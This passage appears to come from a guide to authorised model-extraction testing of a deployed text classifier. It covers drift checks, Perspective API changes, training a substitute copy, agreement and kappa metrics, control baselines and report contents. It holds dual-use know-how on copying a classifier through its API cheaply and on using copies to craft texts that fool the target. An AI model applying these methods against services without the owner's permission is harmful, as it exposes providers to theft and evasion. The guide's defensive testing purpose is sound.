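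Failures can make the result for one class far less certain than the overall figure. Suppose the sample contains 200 complaints, according to the human labels, and 24 of the 60 texts with no answer are complaints. Calls then failed for 12 percent of complaints, compared with 2 percent of everything else. If the copy agrees with the target on 141 of the 176 answered complaints, its agreement on those is 80.1 percent, but its agreement on all 200 could be anywhere from 70.5 to 82.5 percent, depending on the 24 missing answers.

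The missing answers affect the comparison with the control model less, because both the copy and the control can still classify the 60 texts. Where they give the same class, the target's answer would have changed both scores equally. If they differ on only 10 of the 60, the missing answers can change the copy's lead by at most 10 texts, or half a percentage point.

### Does the target repeat itself?

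Some classifiers give slightly different answers to the same text. The cause may be random choices in a language model, servers that run different versions, or a defence that adds noise. The team has to know how often this happens before it can recognise a real change in the classifier.

In the invented test, the team sends the 200 pilot texts twice more, first within minutes and then a day later, for a total of 400 calls. The normal rate of change is the share of these repeats whose class differs from the first answer. The team should also ask the owner whether the service stores answers to texts it has already seen. If it does, the repeats will look perfectly stable and the team will miss an update in its later checks.

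If 4 of the 400 repeats differ, the measured rate is 1 percent, though with so few changes the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3 to 2.5 percent. The rate also limits how often any copy can agree with the target. If two answers to the same text differ 1 percent of the time, even a copy that always gives the target's most common answer for each text will agree with it on only 99.0 to 99.5 percent of texts.

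### Changes in commercial services

The best evidence on how often such services change comes from *HAPI* (2022). Chen, Jin and colleagues sent the same test data to commercial text, speech and image services between 2020 and 2022, and performance shifted in more than 60 percent of the 63 combinations of service and dataset. An earlier study, *Did the Model Change?* (2021), found significant shifts in 12 of 36 cases within about a year.

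Text services differed greatly in how much they changed. The accuracy of Google's and Baidu's sentiment services stayed the same in all three years, on all four collections of reviews. Amazon's accuracy on IMDB film reviews was also fairly stable, at 79.1, 78.0 and 78.1 percent, but on average only 88.6 percent of its answers were the same from one survey to another.

Most of the changes behind that average happened in one year. Liang and colleagues found that 83.2 percent of Amazon's answers stayed the same from 2020 to 2021, and 99.4 percent from 2021 to 2022. HAPI recorded only positive or negative labels for these reviews, so every changed answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Since accuracy fell by 1.1 points, the new version must have corrected about 7.9 percent of the answers and introduced errors in about 8.9 percent.

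An extraction test that ran across this update would have failed even with a perfect copy of the 2020 version, because the 2020 and 2021 versions agreed on only 83.2 percent of the reviews. The service was still about as easy to copy after the update. When Liang and colleagues trained and tested a copy within each year, agreement fell by 2.4 points from 2020 to 2021, which they didn't consider statistically significant.

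A deployed model's behavior can also change within months. The accuracy of an IBM service that finds names in text fell from 50 to 45 percent on one dataset between March and August 2022.

### Drift checks during the run

The simplest way to reduce the risk of an update during the run is to finish quickly. At 10 calls a second, all the calls in the invented example take 25 minutes. A slower run needs regular checks for changes, and a fast one should have them too, since each check costs 14 cents.

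The team picks 100 of the everyday pilot messages and sends the same 100 at ten checkpoints: one before the main run, one after it and eight spread evenly between. Each time, it counts how many classes differ from the first pilot answers. If 1 percent normally change, the chance that five or more of the 100 do so at one checkpoint is

$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{100}{k}\,0.01^{k}\,0.99^{100-k}\approx 0.0034$$

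or about 0.34 percent. Over ten checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm is around 3.4 percent. Five changes are therefore a good reason to stop.

But the pilot gives only a rough estimate of the normal rate. If the true rate were 2.5 percent, five or more changes would appear at about one checkpoint in nine. The team can tell an update from random variation by sending the same 100 texts again immediately. After an update, mostly the same texts will have changed, and to the same new classes, whereas random variation will affect different texts each time.

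The check also misses small updates. An update that raised the share of changed answers to 10 percent would trigger the alarm 98 percent of the time, but one that raised it to 3 percent would do so only 18 percent of the time. Comparing the probabilities helps, because they can change while the class stays the same. On IMDB reviews whose class hadn't changed, Amazon's average confidence rose by 7.8 points between surveys. Such a shift would also affect a copy trained on probabilities.

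*Did the Model Change?* describes a way to choose the test texts adaptively, which can measure changes in a service's pattern of errors with up to 90 percent fewer texts than random sampling. The invented team does not need this method because each check costs 14 cents, but a team testing an expensive service might.

#### After an alarm

1. Stop sending query and held-out texts.
2. Record the time of the alarm and of the last checkpoint without one. The change happened somewhere in between, so every answer from that interval is suspect.
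3. Ask the owner what changed, and whether they can restore the earlier version.
4. If they can't, either start again with the new version or finish the test using only answers from before the last good checkpoint.

The team should never combine answers from two versions of the classifier in one result. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* used a face recognition service's 2021 predictions where the 2022 ones were missing. That may be acceptable in a broad comparison of providers, but in an extraction test it would compare the copy with a model whose answers were not used to train it.

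An update to the classifier late in the run does less damage if the team collects the held-out answers first, then the validation answers and finally the query texts. Suppose the alarm comes after about 7,100 query texts and the last good checkpoint was after about 5,700. The team can still report agreement for every query set up to 5,000 texts and loses only the last point on the curve. If it had left the held-out texts until the end, it would have no held-out answers from the same version of the classifier to test those copies against.

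### Perspective API

Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity from 0 to 1, is an example of a service that changes without version numbers. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run it since 2017. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it. They report that Jigsaw retrained the model silently, published no list of changes and gave users no way to stay with an earlier version. An online group announced some updates, but Jigsaw said the group couldn't cover them all.

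In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) took roughly 99,000 prompts that Perspective had scored by September 2020 and scored them again in February 2023. The number scoring above the usual threshold of 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper calls this a 49 percent drop, though its own counts give 46 percent. About a tenth of all the prompts had changed class.

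Scores also changed over much shorter gaps. HELM, a public ranking of language models, had been running for about six months when Pozzobon and colleagues scored its texts again. The results changed for 13 of its 37 models, and one model moved from 35th place to 23rd. One toxicity measure also dropped from 33.2 to 23.6 percent for a toxicity-reduction method published only months earlier. The researchers found no announcement that explained the change.

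They recommend dating every score. For rankings that keep growing, they suggest a fixed control set that the organisers rescore whenever they add a model. If the control scores change, the organisers should rescore all earlier models or mark their results as outdated. The drift checks above apply the same idea within a single run.

Perspective also had an undocumented limit of 501 characters, according to Hartmann and colleagues. It ignored any text after that point, so a long comment that turned abusive at the end could be scored as harmless. The call would still succeed, with nothing unusual in the log. A team that discovers such a limit should mark every text that exceeds it, because the target and the copy may have processed different amounts of the text.

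The service will close after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the company stopped taking requests for access and higher quotas in February. Anyone with existing access and permission has to collect every answer, including repeats, before it closes. After that, nobody will be able to check a published agreement figure against the live service. Liang and colleagues had the same problem when Microsoft closed its emotion recognition service, and one cell of their results is still empty.

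Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. A team could train a copy on some of these and test it on others without calling the API. The result would apply only to the service as it was when it produced the scores.

### When to halt the run

The team should agree with the owner on rules for stopping the run, and the script should apply as many of them as possible automatically.

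A slowdown that customers can notice is the most urgent problem. The script can measure only its own response times, so it can pause when they stay at, say, double the pilot's average or higher for two minutes. The service's owner can see response times for all users and should watch them during the first hour. If the service recovers when the script pauses, the team's calls probably caused the slowdown, and the team should resume at a lower rate only if the owner agrees.

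The team stops sending calls as soon as the owner raises any alert, even if the team is sure that its calls are harmless. The owner's staff may be dealing with a real attack at the same time and can't investigate it properly while thousands of test messages arrive. The person watching the run therefore needs a way to stop the script within seconds, even if it runs on a rented server, where closing a laptop won't stop it.

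The script counts calls and stops the run at the limit. If 300 texts remain, the team asks in writing for an extension or reports a smaller test.

Personal data can turn up unexpectedly. A public message may contain a medical detail that the earlier search missed or, much worse, a reply may contain part of another customer's message. The team should stop, restrict access to the affected rows and tell the owner what it found, without copying the data into an email. It shouldn't send the same text again to see whether the leak recurs, because that could expose more personal data.

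Only the people named in the authorisation can restart the run. The team repeats the drift check before sending anything else, because the owner may have fixed the problem by changing the model.

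## Training the copy and deciding what its agreement shows

Once the target's answers are logged, the rest of the work needs no more API calls. Training the copy may take an afternoon. Interpreting its agreement score takes more care, because a model trained without any of the target's answers can still agree with the target most of the time.

### Fitting the substitute to the answers

The team starts from the pretrained model that the specification names, adds a new output layer with one score per class, and trains the whole model on the logged texts and replies. The training objective stays the same whether the target returns scores, probabilities or hard labels, as in *Neural Honeytrace* (2025), a paper on watermarking models against extraction. For a classifier, the usual penalty for departing from the target's answers is the cross-entropy loss. Write *t* for the target's probability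 for a class and *s* for the substitute's:

$$\text{Loss}=-\sum_j t_j\,\log s_j$$

Suppose the target gives a message 0.08 for "other", 0.11 for "question" and 0.81 for "complaint". A substitute that gives 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45 has a loss of 0.90. One that gives 0.10, 0.15 and 0.75 has a loss of 0.63, close to the minimum of 0.62 for a perfect match.

If the API returns only the label "complaint", *t* is 1 for that class and 0 for the others, and the loss becomes −log *s* for "complaint". The second substitute then has a loss of 0.29, which keeps falling as its score for "complaint" approaches 1. Training on hard labels therefore raises the copy's score for the returned class towards 1, even on messages where the target was uncertain.

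The team can reasonably start with the settings that He and colleagues used to train BERT copies: four passes through the data, 64 texts at a time, and a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.00005. It then tries a few alternatives, saves the model after each pass, and keeps the version that agrees with the target most often on the validation set.

The random seed also affects the result, because it determines the new layer's initial weights and the order of the texts. In the invented test, five runs that differ only in their seed agree with the target on 89.3, 89.6, 90.0, 90.2 and 90.4 percent of the held-out messages. An attacker would keep the copy with the best validation score, so the team does the same, which here gives the copy with 90.0 percent agreement. The team also reports all five results. Switching to the copy with 90.4 percent would mean using the held-out set to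 choose the copy.

### A strong starting model matters more than a matching one

Older results suggest that an attacker loses little by not knowing the target's architecture. Krishna and colleagues copied MNLI classifiers built on BERT-large and BERT-base. When the target used BERT-large, a BERT-large copy reached 77.8 percent accuracy and a BERT-base copy reached 72.5 percent. When the target used BERT-base, the BERT-large copy was still slightly more accurate than the BERT-base copy, at 76.3 against 75.7 percent. They also copied a BERT-large question-answering model with XLNet, a stronger language model of a different type, and the word-overlap score rose from 86.1 to 89.2.

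Xuanli He and colleagues used BERT-base to copy six AG News classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The copies' accuracy varied little with the target's model, from 89.3 to 90.5 percent. Using the same model as the target mattered much more when the copy was used to develop attacks. When both used BERT-base, 47.5 percent of the misspelled texts designed to fool the copy also fooled the target, compared with 27.7 percent when the target used RoBERTa-large.

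These experiments report accuracy, which can hide differences in agreement. *HateBench* (2025) measured agreement on hate speech detectors and also found that more powerful substitutes make better copies. In *Model Privacy* (2025), the attacker copies a hate speech detector by putting a two-layer network on top of a public sentence encoder. This takes less compute if the encoder stays fixed, because only the small network needs training.

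A team testing today should use a strong current model that the assumed attacker could download. A copy built on BERT would probably understate the risk.

### Hard labels and noisy answers

In 2019, hiding the probabilities gave the target little protection. Training on hard labels cost Krishna and colleagues' copy only 0.7 points of agreement on SST-2, and on MNLI agreement fell from 82.2 to 80.9 percent. He and colleagues found similarly small losses in accuracy in 2021, and also tested a defence that adds random noise to the probabilities. The table gives accuracies in percent, with the strongest noise they tried:

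| Target | Queries | Copy from probabilities | Copy from hard labels | Target with noise | Copy of the noisy target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot reviews | 22,142 | 85.3 | 84.6 | 63.2 | 82.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 520,000 | 94.1 | 93.7 | 87.8 | 92.5 |
| AG News topics | 112,000 | 90.5 | 90.0 | 76.4 | 89.0 |
| Blog topics | 7,098 | 88.2 | 85.6 | 62.2 | 81.8 |

The blog copy lost the most from hard labels, 2.6 points. It had the fewest queries and ten topics to learn, so it had to learn more from each answer. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, likewise found that probabilities improved a copy's accuracy by about 4 percent when the attacker had few suitable texts, and that this advantage disappeared when the attacker had more of them. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* also says that an attacker who sees only labels may succeed by sending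 more queries.

This evidence seems to conflict with Dreadnode's *Extraction*, a security vendor's guide to its own testing tool, which says that rounding or truncating the probabilities "slows extraction sharply". That may be true for a few hundred queries, but the published results on text suggest that the effect is small for several thousand. In any case, many real APIs already return only the top class, according to *Examining the Threat Landscape*, a paper on image classifiers.

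If the owner is considering hiding the probabilities, the team can test the effect without paying for more calls. Working on a copy of the log, the team deletes everything except the winning class from each logged response, trains five more substitutes on that copy and compares the results with those of the earlier substitutes.

In the noise experiments, each copy was more accurate than the noisy service it learned from. He and colleagues leave the reason for future work. The random errors probably partly cancel out over thousands of examples, so the copy learns the underlying classifier. On the blog posts, the copy was right 81.8 percent of the time and the noisy target 62.2 percent, so they must have disagreed on at least 19.6 percent of the texts. A team that measured only agreement would call this extraction a failure, even though it would give a rival a more accurate classifier than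 the one the provider sells.

### What a model can score without the answers

Any copy should easily beat the 60 percent agreement of a program that labels every message "other".

The control model is a harder comparison. It starts from the same pretrained model as the copy and goes through the same tuning, but it learns from human labels. In the invented test, one annotator labels 1,000 of the public messages. The annotator needs a clear definition of each class, because a control that has learned the wrong definitions makes the copy look better than it is. If a public dataset with the same classes exists, the team should use it too, since an attacker would.

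| Model | Labels used for training | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Always "other" | None | 60% |
| Control | 1,000 from an annotator | 84% |
| Copy | 1,000 from the target | 85% |
| Copy | 10,000 from the target | 90% |

The target's answers added 6 points to what the team could achieve without them. But the copy trained on 1,000 answers beat the control by only 1 point, which could easily be chance. Most of the gain seems to come from having ten times as many labels, which would take an annotator about 56 hours to produce.

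The copy's 6-point lead over the control needs its own interval. Of the 1,940 held-out messages that the target answered, the copy matches the target on 1,746 and the control matches it on 1,630. These totals include 175 messages that only the copy matches and 59 that only the control matches. The paired formula given for the held-out set puts the lead at 6.0 points, plus or minus 1.5. Treating the two scores as separate samples would widen the margin to 2.1 points, because that calculation ignores the tendency of both models to disagree with the target on the same messages.

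An owner willing to help can also retrain the classifier on the original data with a different seed. The agreement between the two versions gives an upper reference point for the copy. If they agreed on only 93 percent of messages, a copy that agreed with the target on 90 percent would be nearly as close to it as the retrained version.

### Correcting for chance with Cohen's kappa

Two models that ignored the text and picked classes at random would still agree sometimes, and they would agree more often if one class were very common. Cohen's kappa, a statistic developed for comparing two human raters, corrects for this. Let *t* be the share of messages that the target puts in a class and *s* the share that the copy puts there. If their choices were unrelated, both would choose that class on a share *ts* of the messages. The agreement expected by chance is the sum over all the classes:

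$$A_{\text{chance}}=\sum_c t_c\,s_c$$

If both models label 60 percent of the messages "other", 30 percent "question" and 10 percent "complaint", this comes to 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Agreement can therefore exceed chance by at most 0.54, and the copy exceeds it by 0.90 − 0.46 = 0.44. Kappa is the ratio of the two:

$$\kappa=\frac{A-A_{\text{chance}}}{1-A_{\text{chance}}}=\frac{0.90-0.46}{1-0.46}=0.81$$

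The program that always answers "other" has a kappa of 0 because its observed agreement equals its expected agreement, 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

Kappa also makes tasks with different class shares easier to compare. The more common answer was correct for 62.1 percent of the yes-or-no questions that Krishna and colleagues used. If both the target and the copy gave the two answers in those proportions, they would agree by chance 52.9 percent of the time. On that assumption, the copy's 72.5 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.42, and the 84.7 percent agreement reached with fifty times as many queries to 0.67.

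Kappa only removes the agreement that blind guessing would produce, so the control model is still needed. The control in the invented example has a kappa of 0.70 even though it learned nothing from the target.

### Agreement by class and between probabilities

A table of the target's classes against the copy's shows where the two models differ. Scaled to 1,000 answered messages, the invented results are:

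| Target's class | Copy: other | Copy: question | Copy: complaint | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 560 | 30 | 10 | 93.3% |
| Question | 30 | 260 | 10 | 86.7% |
| Complaint | 10 | 10 | 80 | 80.0% |

The copy labels about as many messages as complaints as the target does, but the target labels a fifth of those messages differently. The 80 percent agreement on complaints is uncertain by nearly 6 percentage points either way because the target labelled only about 194 held-out messages as complaints.

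A rival who only wants to find complaints could treat the other two classes as one. The copy and the target would then agree on 96 percent of messages, but a program that never reports a complaint would already agree with the target on 90 percent. The kappa for this two-way decision is 0.78, slightly lower than for all three classes.

If the target returns probabilities, the team can also measure how closely the copy reproduces its confidence. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the held-out texts:

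$$D=\sum_j t_j\,\log\frac{t_j}{s_j}$$

The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. In the earlier example, the target gave "complaint" a probability of 0.81 for one message. A copy that gives 0.75 has a divergence of 0.01 on that message, while one that gives 0.45 has a divergence of 0.28. Both copies count as fully agreeing with the target because they choose "complaint", but the difference would matter to a rival who forwards only the most certain complaints to a manager. For a target that returns a single number, such as a toxicity score, a team can use R² instead, as *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* does. R² is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a copy that is no better than always predicting the average score.

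### Reading the curve

Each nested query subset gives one point on the curve:

| Query texts | Attack cost | Agreement | Range over five runs | Lead over the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2.80 | 85% | 83.1–86.0% | 1 point |
| 2,000 | $4.20 | 87% | 85.8–87.6% | 3 points |
| 5,000 | $8.40 | 89% | 88.2–89.6% | 5 points |
| 10,000 | $15.40 | 90% | 89.3–90.4% | 6 points |

Going from 1,000 to 2,000 texts costs $1.40 and adds 2 points of agreement, while going from 5,000 to 10,000 costs $7 and adds 1. An attacker can get most of the final agreement for a few dollars, which an owner who considers only the last row would miss. The ranges in the last two rows overlap slightly, so a single run of each could have put the smaller query set ahead.

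The curve is still rising at 10,000 texts, so the test hasn't found the highest agreement this attack can reach. Extending the curve by eye is risky because curves don't always flatten smoothly. When He et al. queried their blog classifier with news articles, the copy was right 18.0 percent of the time after about 710 queries, 32.9 percent after about 3,550, and 83.1 percent after 7,098. A test that stopped halfway would have greatly underestimated how well news articles work against this classifier.

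### Does the invented copy meet the criterion?

On the answered messages, the copy agrees with the deployed classifier exactly 90.0 percent of the time and leads the control model by 6.0 points, so it nominally meets both of the specification's conditions.

The copy doesn't securely meet the criteria. Given sampling error and the 60 unanswered messages, its agreement on all everyday traffic is plausibly between about 86 and 92 percent. The lead could be as small as 4.5 points, and two of the five training runs finished below 90 percent.

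The measured sample reached both thresholds, but the test can't show whether agreement on all everyday traffic is above or below 90 percent. More held-out messages would help if the true figure were some distance from 90 percent. At a true agreement of 91 percent, it would normally take about 3,100 answered messages to bring the margin of error down to 1 point. If the true figure is almost exactly 90 percent, no affordable sample will settle the question. The owner rarely needs to know, because a copy with 89 percent agreement threatens the business about as much as one with 91 percent.

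### Is 0.9 a functional clone?

Dreadnode's guide uses a simpler rule, that agreement above about 0.9 means an attacker has "a functional clone". This is convenient for a quick scan, but it can produce both false positives and false negatives.

In the guide's example, an attack used a few hundred queries to copy a two-class fraud classifier, reaching an agreement of about 0.94. If the target labeled 6 percent of the transactions as fraudulent, a program that approved every transaction would also score 0.94, though it would be useless to a rival or a fraudster. On a task with public training data, a control model might also pass 0.9, and then a high score would show only that the task is easy.

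A copy whose agreement with the original is below 0.9 can still be valuable. The copy that He and colleagues made of the noisy blog classifier agreed with it on at most 80.4 percent of texts but was far more accurate than the classifier. An attacker who sends thousands of fraudulent messages may also be content with a copy that predicts the filter's answer four times out of five.

Dreadnode's tool also reports agreement for each class, the divergence between the two models' probabilities and how agreement changes with the number of queries. These would expose the program that approves everything. But at the invented company's prices, 50,000 answers cost $70, which is too little to support another rule of thumb in the guide, that if a copy took 50,000 queries, "your API pricing already defends you".

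### Does extraction only save the cost of labels?

Shafran and colleagues argue that researchers often exaggerate the threat of copying. Most attacks assume that the attacker already has texts similar to the target's training data. Someone with those texts could pay people to label them and train a classifier without using the API. On this view, the target is a "labeling oracle" that gives the attacker only labels.

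One experiment gave an attacker a random part of the training texts of an MNLI classifier with 83.6 percent accuracy. The copy reached 77.9 percent with a tenth of the texts and 81.9 percent with half of them. Models trained on the original human labels did as well as copies trained on the target's hard labels, and the copies did not learn faster. When the attacker had half of the texts, adding queries from other sources raised accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points.

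The invented results are consistent with this, since training on 1,000 answers from the target helped hardly more than training on 1,000 from an annotator. The team can test this directly by having people label all 10,000 query texts and training a second control on those labels. If that control agreed with the target as often as the copy does, the attacker would have gained only cheap labels from the target.

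The argument about cost is weaker. Shafran and colleagues suggest that hiring people to label the texts may often be cheaper than querying the target, and they use a price of 4 cents a label for a set of images. At that price, labels for the 11,000 query and validation texts in the invented test would cost $440, compared with $15.40 for querying the target. An attacker who needs cheap labels therefore has a good reason to query, although a saving of about $425 is unlikely to persuade a large company to break a contract.

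Some labels cost much more than 4 cents. If a lawyer has to read each text for two minutes at $150 an hour, 11,000 labels cost $55,000. Other labels record something that happened later, such as whether the customer cancelled, and no annotator can produce them by reading the message. Shafran and colleagues accept that their calculation doesn't hold everywhere, and give the example of medical data, where collection is the main expense because it requires equipment and access to suppliers. In such cases, copying the classifier helps an attacker only if he can use texts or images from somewhere else.

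The objection also doesn't cover attackers who want a copy to practice on, because Shafran and colleagues explicitly limit their study to attacks that aim for accuracy. These attackers need the copy to reproduce the target's mistakes. A study by He and colleagues found that texts designed to fool a copy also fooled the target more often than texts produced without one, sometimes at least twice as often.

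A team with human labels for the held-out set can check how many of the target's mistakes the copy has learned. Suppose the invented target is wrong on 155 of the 1,940 answered messages. The copy gives the same wrong class on 93 of them, and the control does so on 54. Those 39 extra matches make up a third of the copy's lead over the control in agreement with the target, although they come from only 8 percent of the messages. The owner of a spam filter would worry more about these shared mistakes than about the team's saving on labels.

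### What a failed extraction shows

If agreement stays low even after a large number of queries, the better conclusion is that this attack failed with these texts, this substitute and this budget. Dreadnode's guide gives owners the broader conclusion "You held" for the same result.

Krishna and colleagues show how much the choice of query texts matters. They attacked a question-answering model that could also reply that a passage contained no answer. It gave that reply to 97.2 percent of questions made from random words, and the resulting copy scored only 26.6 for word overlap on questions that did have answers. A team that had tried only random words would have called the target safe, but a copy trained using scrambled questions about real Wikipedia passages scored 67.6, against 82.1 for the target.

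Shafran and colleagues built a target that gives plausible but unrelated answers whenever its confidence is low. Copies that relied on unfamiliar texts became less accurate, though the effect was weaker for Wikipedia sentences on MNLI. They point out that no such change can stop an attacker whose queries look like real traffic without also giving real customers worse answers. A failed test with public text is therefore weak evidence that an attacker with real traffic would also fail.

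Before reporting a failure, the team should rule out its own mistakes. If the control model learned the task well from human labels, the substitute and the training script probably work. The team can also run the whole attack on a classifier it trained itself and knows is easy to copy. If that attack fails too, the problem is in the method. If the copy does worse than the control despite having ten times as many labels, the owner should check whether a defence altered the answers.

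To test a defence, the team needs to collect the target's answers to the same texts with the defence on and off, then train a new copy on each set with identical settings. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* does this for language models. It reports that a defence's effectiveness varies with the attack, and that the attacks rank differently depending on the measure. One failed attack is therefore weak evidence of how well the defence that stopped it works. The Alan Turing Institute adds that attackers adapt as they probe, and that skilled ones can need 10 to 50 times fewer queries than fixed defences are designed for, though it gives no source for that range.

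Oliynyk and colleagues encourage researchers to publish negative results, especially from tests of defences, so that others don't spend time and computing power repeating the work. An internal report should include negative results for the same reason. For example, if copies trained on up to 10,000 public messages did no better than the control, the next team should know this so they can try different texts.

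### What the report must contain

A reader should be able to repeat the test from the report, or at least see why another test gave a different result. Oliynyk and colleagues ask for the assumed attacker, the set-up and the evaluation in detail. For a text classifier, the report should state at least this:

| Part | What to state |
|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorised the test, its dates, and when the team will delete the copy and the answers |
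| Target | Version, classes, output detail, length limit, and any defences that were on |
| Assumed attacker | Available texts, knowledge of the architecture, pretrained models and query budget |
| Data | Sources, number of texts in each set, class counts, duplicates removed and any overlap with the target's training data |
| Training | Exact starting model, loss, settings tried, the rule for choosing a version, and the result for every seed |
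| Calls | Attempts, failures, unanswered held-out texts, how often the target repeated its answers, and any drift |
| Comparisons | The commonest class, the control model and how the team labelled its training texts |
| Results | Agreement with its interval, accuracy of the target and the copy, kappa, the table of classes, and the lead over the control |
| Cost | The curve of agreement against attack cost, with the test cost given separately |
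| Failures | Attacks that didn't work, abandoned runs and changes to the plan |

If the team added anything to a basic attack, such as a rule for selecting texts, Oliynyk and colleagues also want the team to run the attack without it, to show what the addition contributed. They recommend publishing the code for reproducibility, but warn that it can make an attack easier for others. A team that has copied a live service can give the owner everything and leave the working scripts out of the public version.

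The main result should be reported with its conditions. For the invented test, it might read: "With 11,000 answers costing $15.40, a copy trained on public messages agreed with the classifier on 90.0 percent of the everyday messages that the classifier answered (95 percent interval 88.7 to 91.3). A model trained on 1,000 human labels, without the classifier's answers, agreed on 84 percent. The classifier failed to answer 3 percent of the messages."
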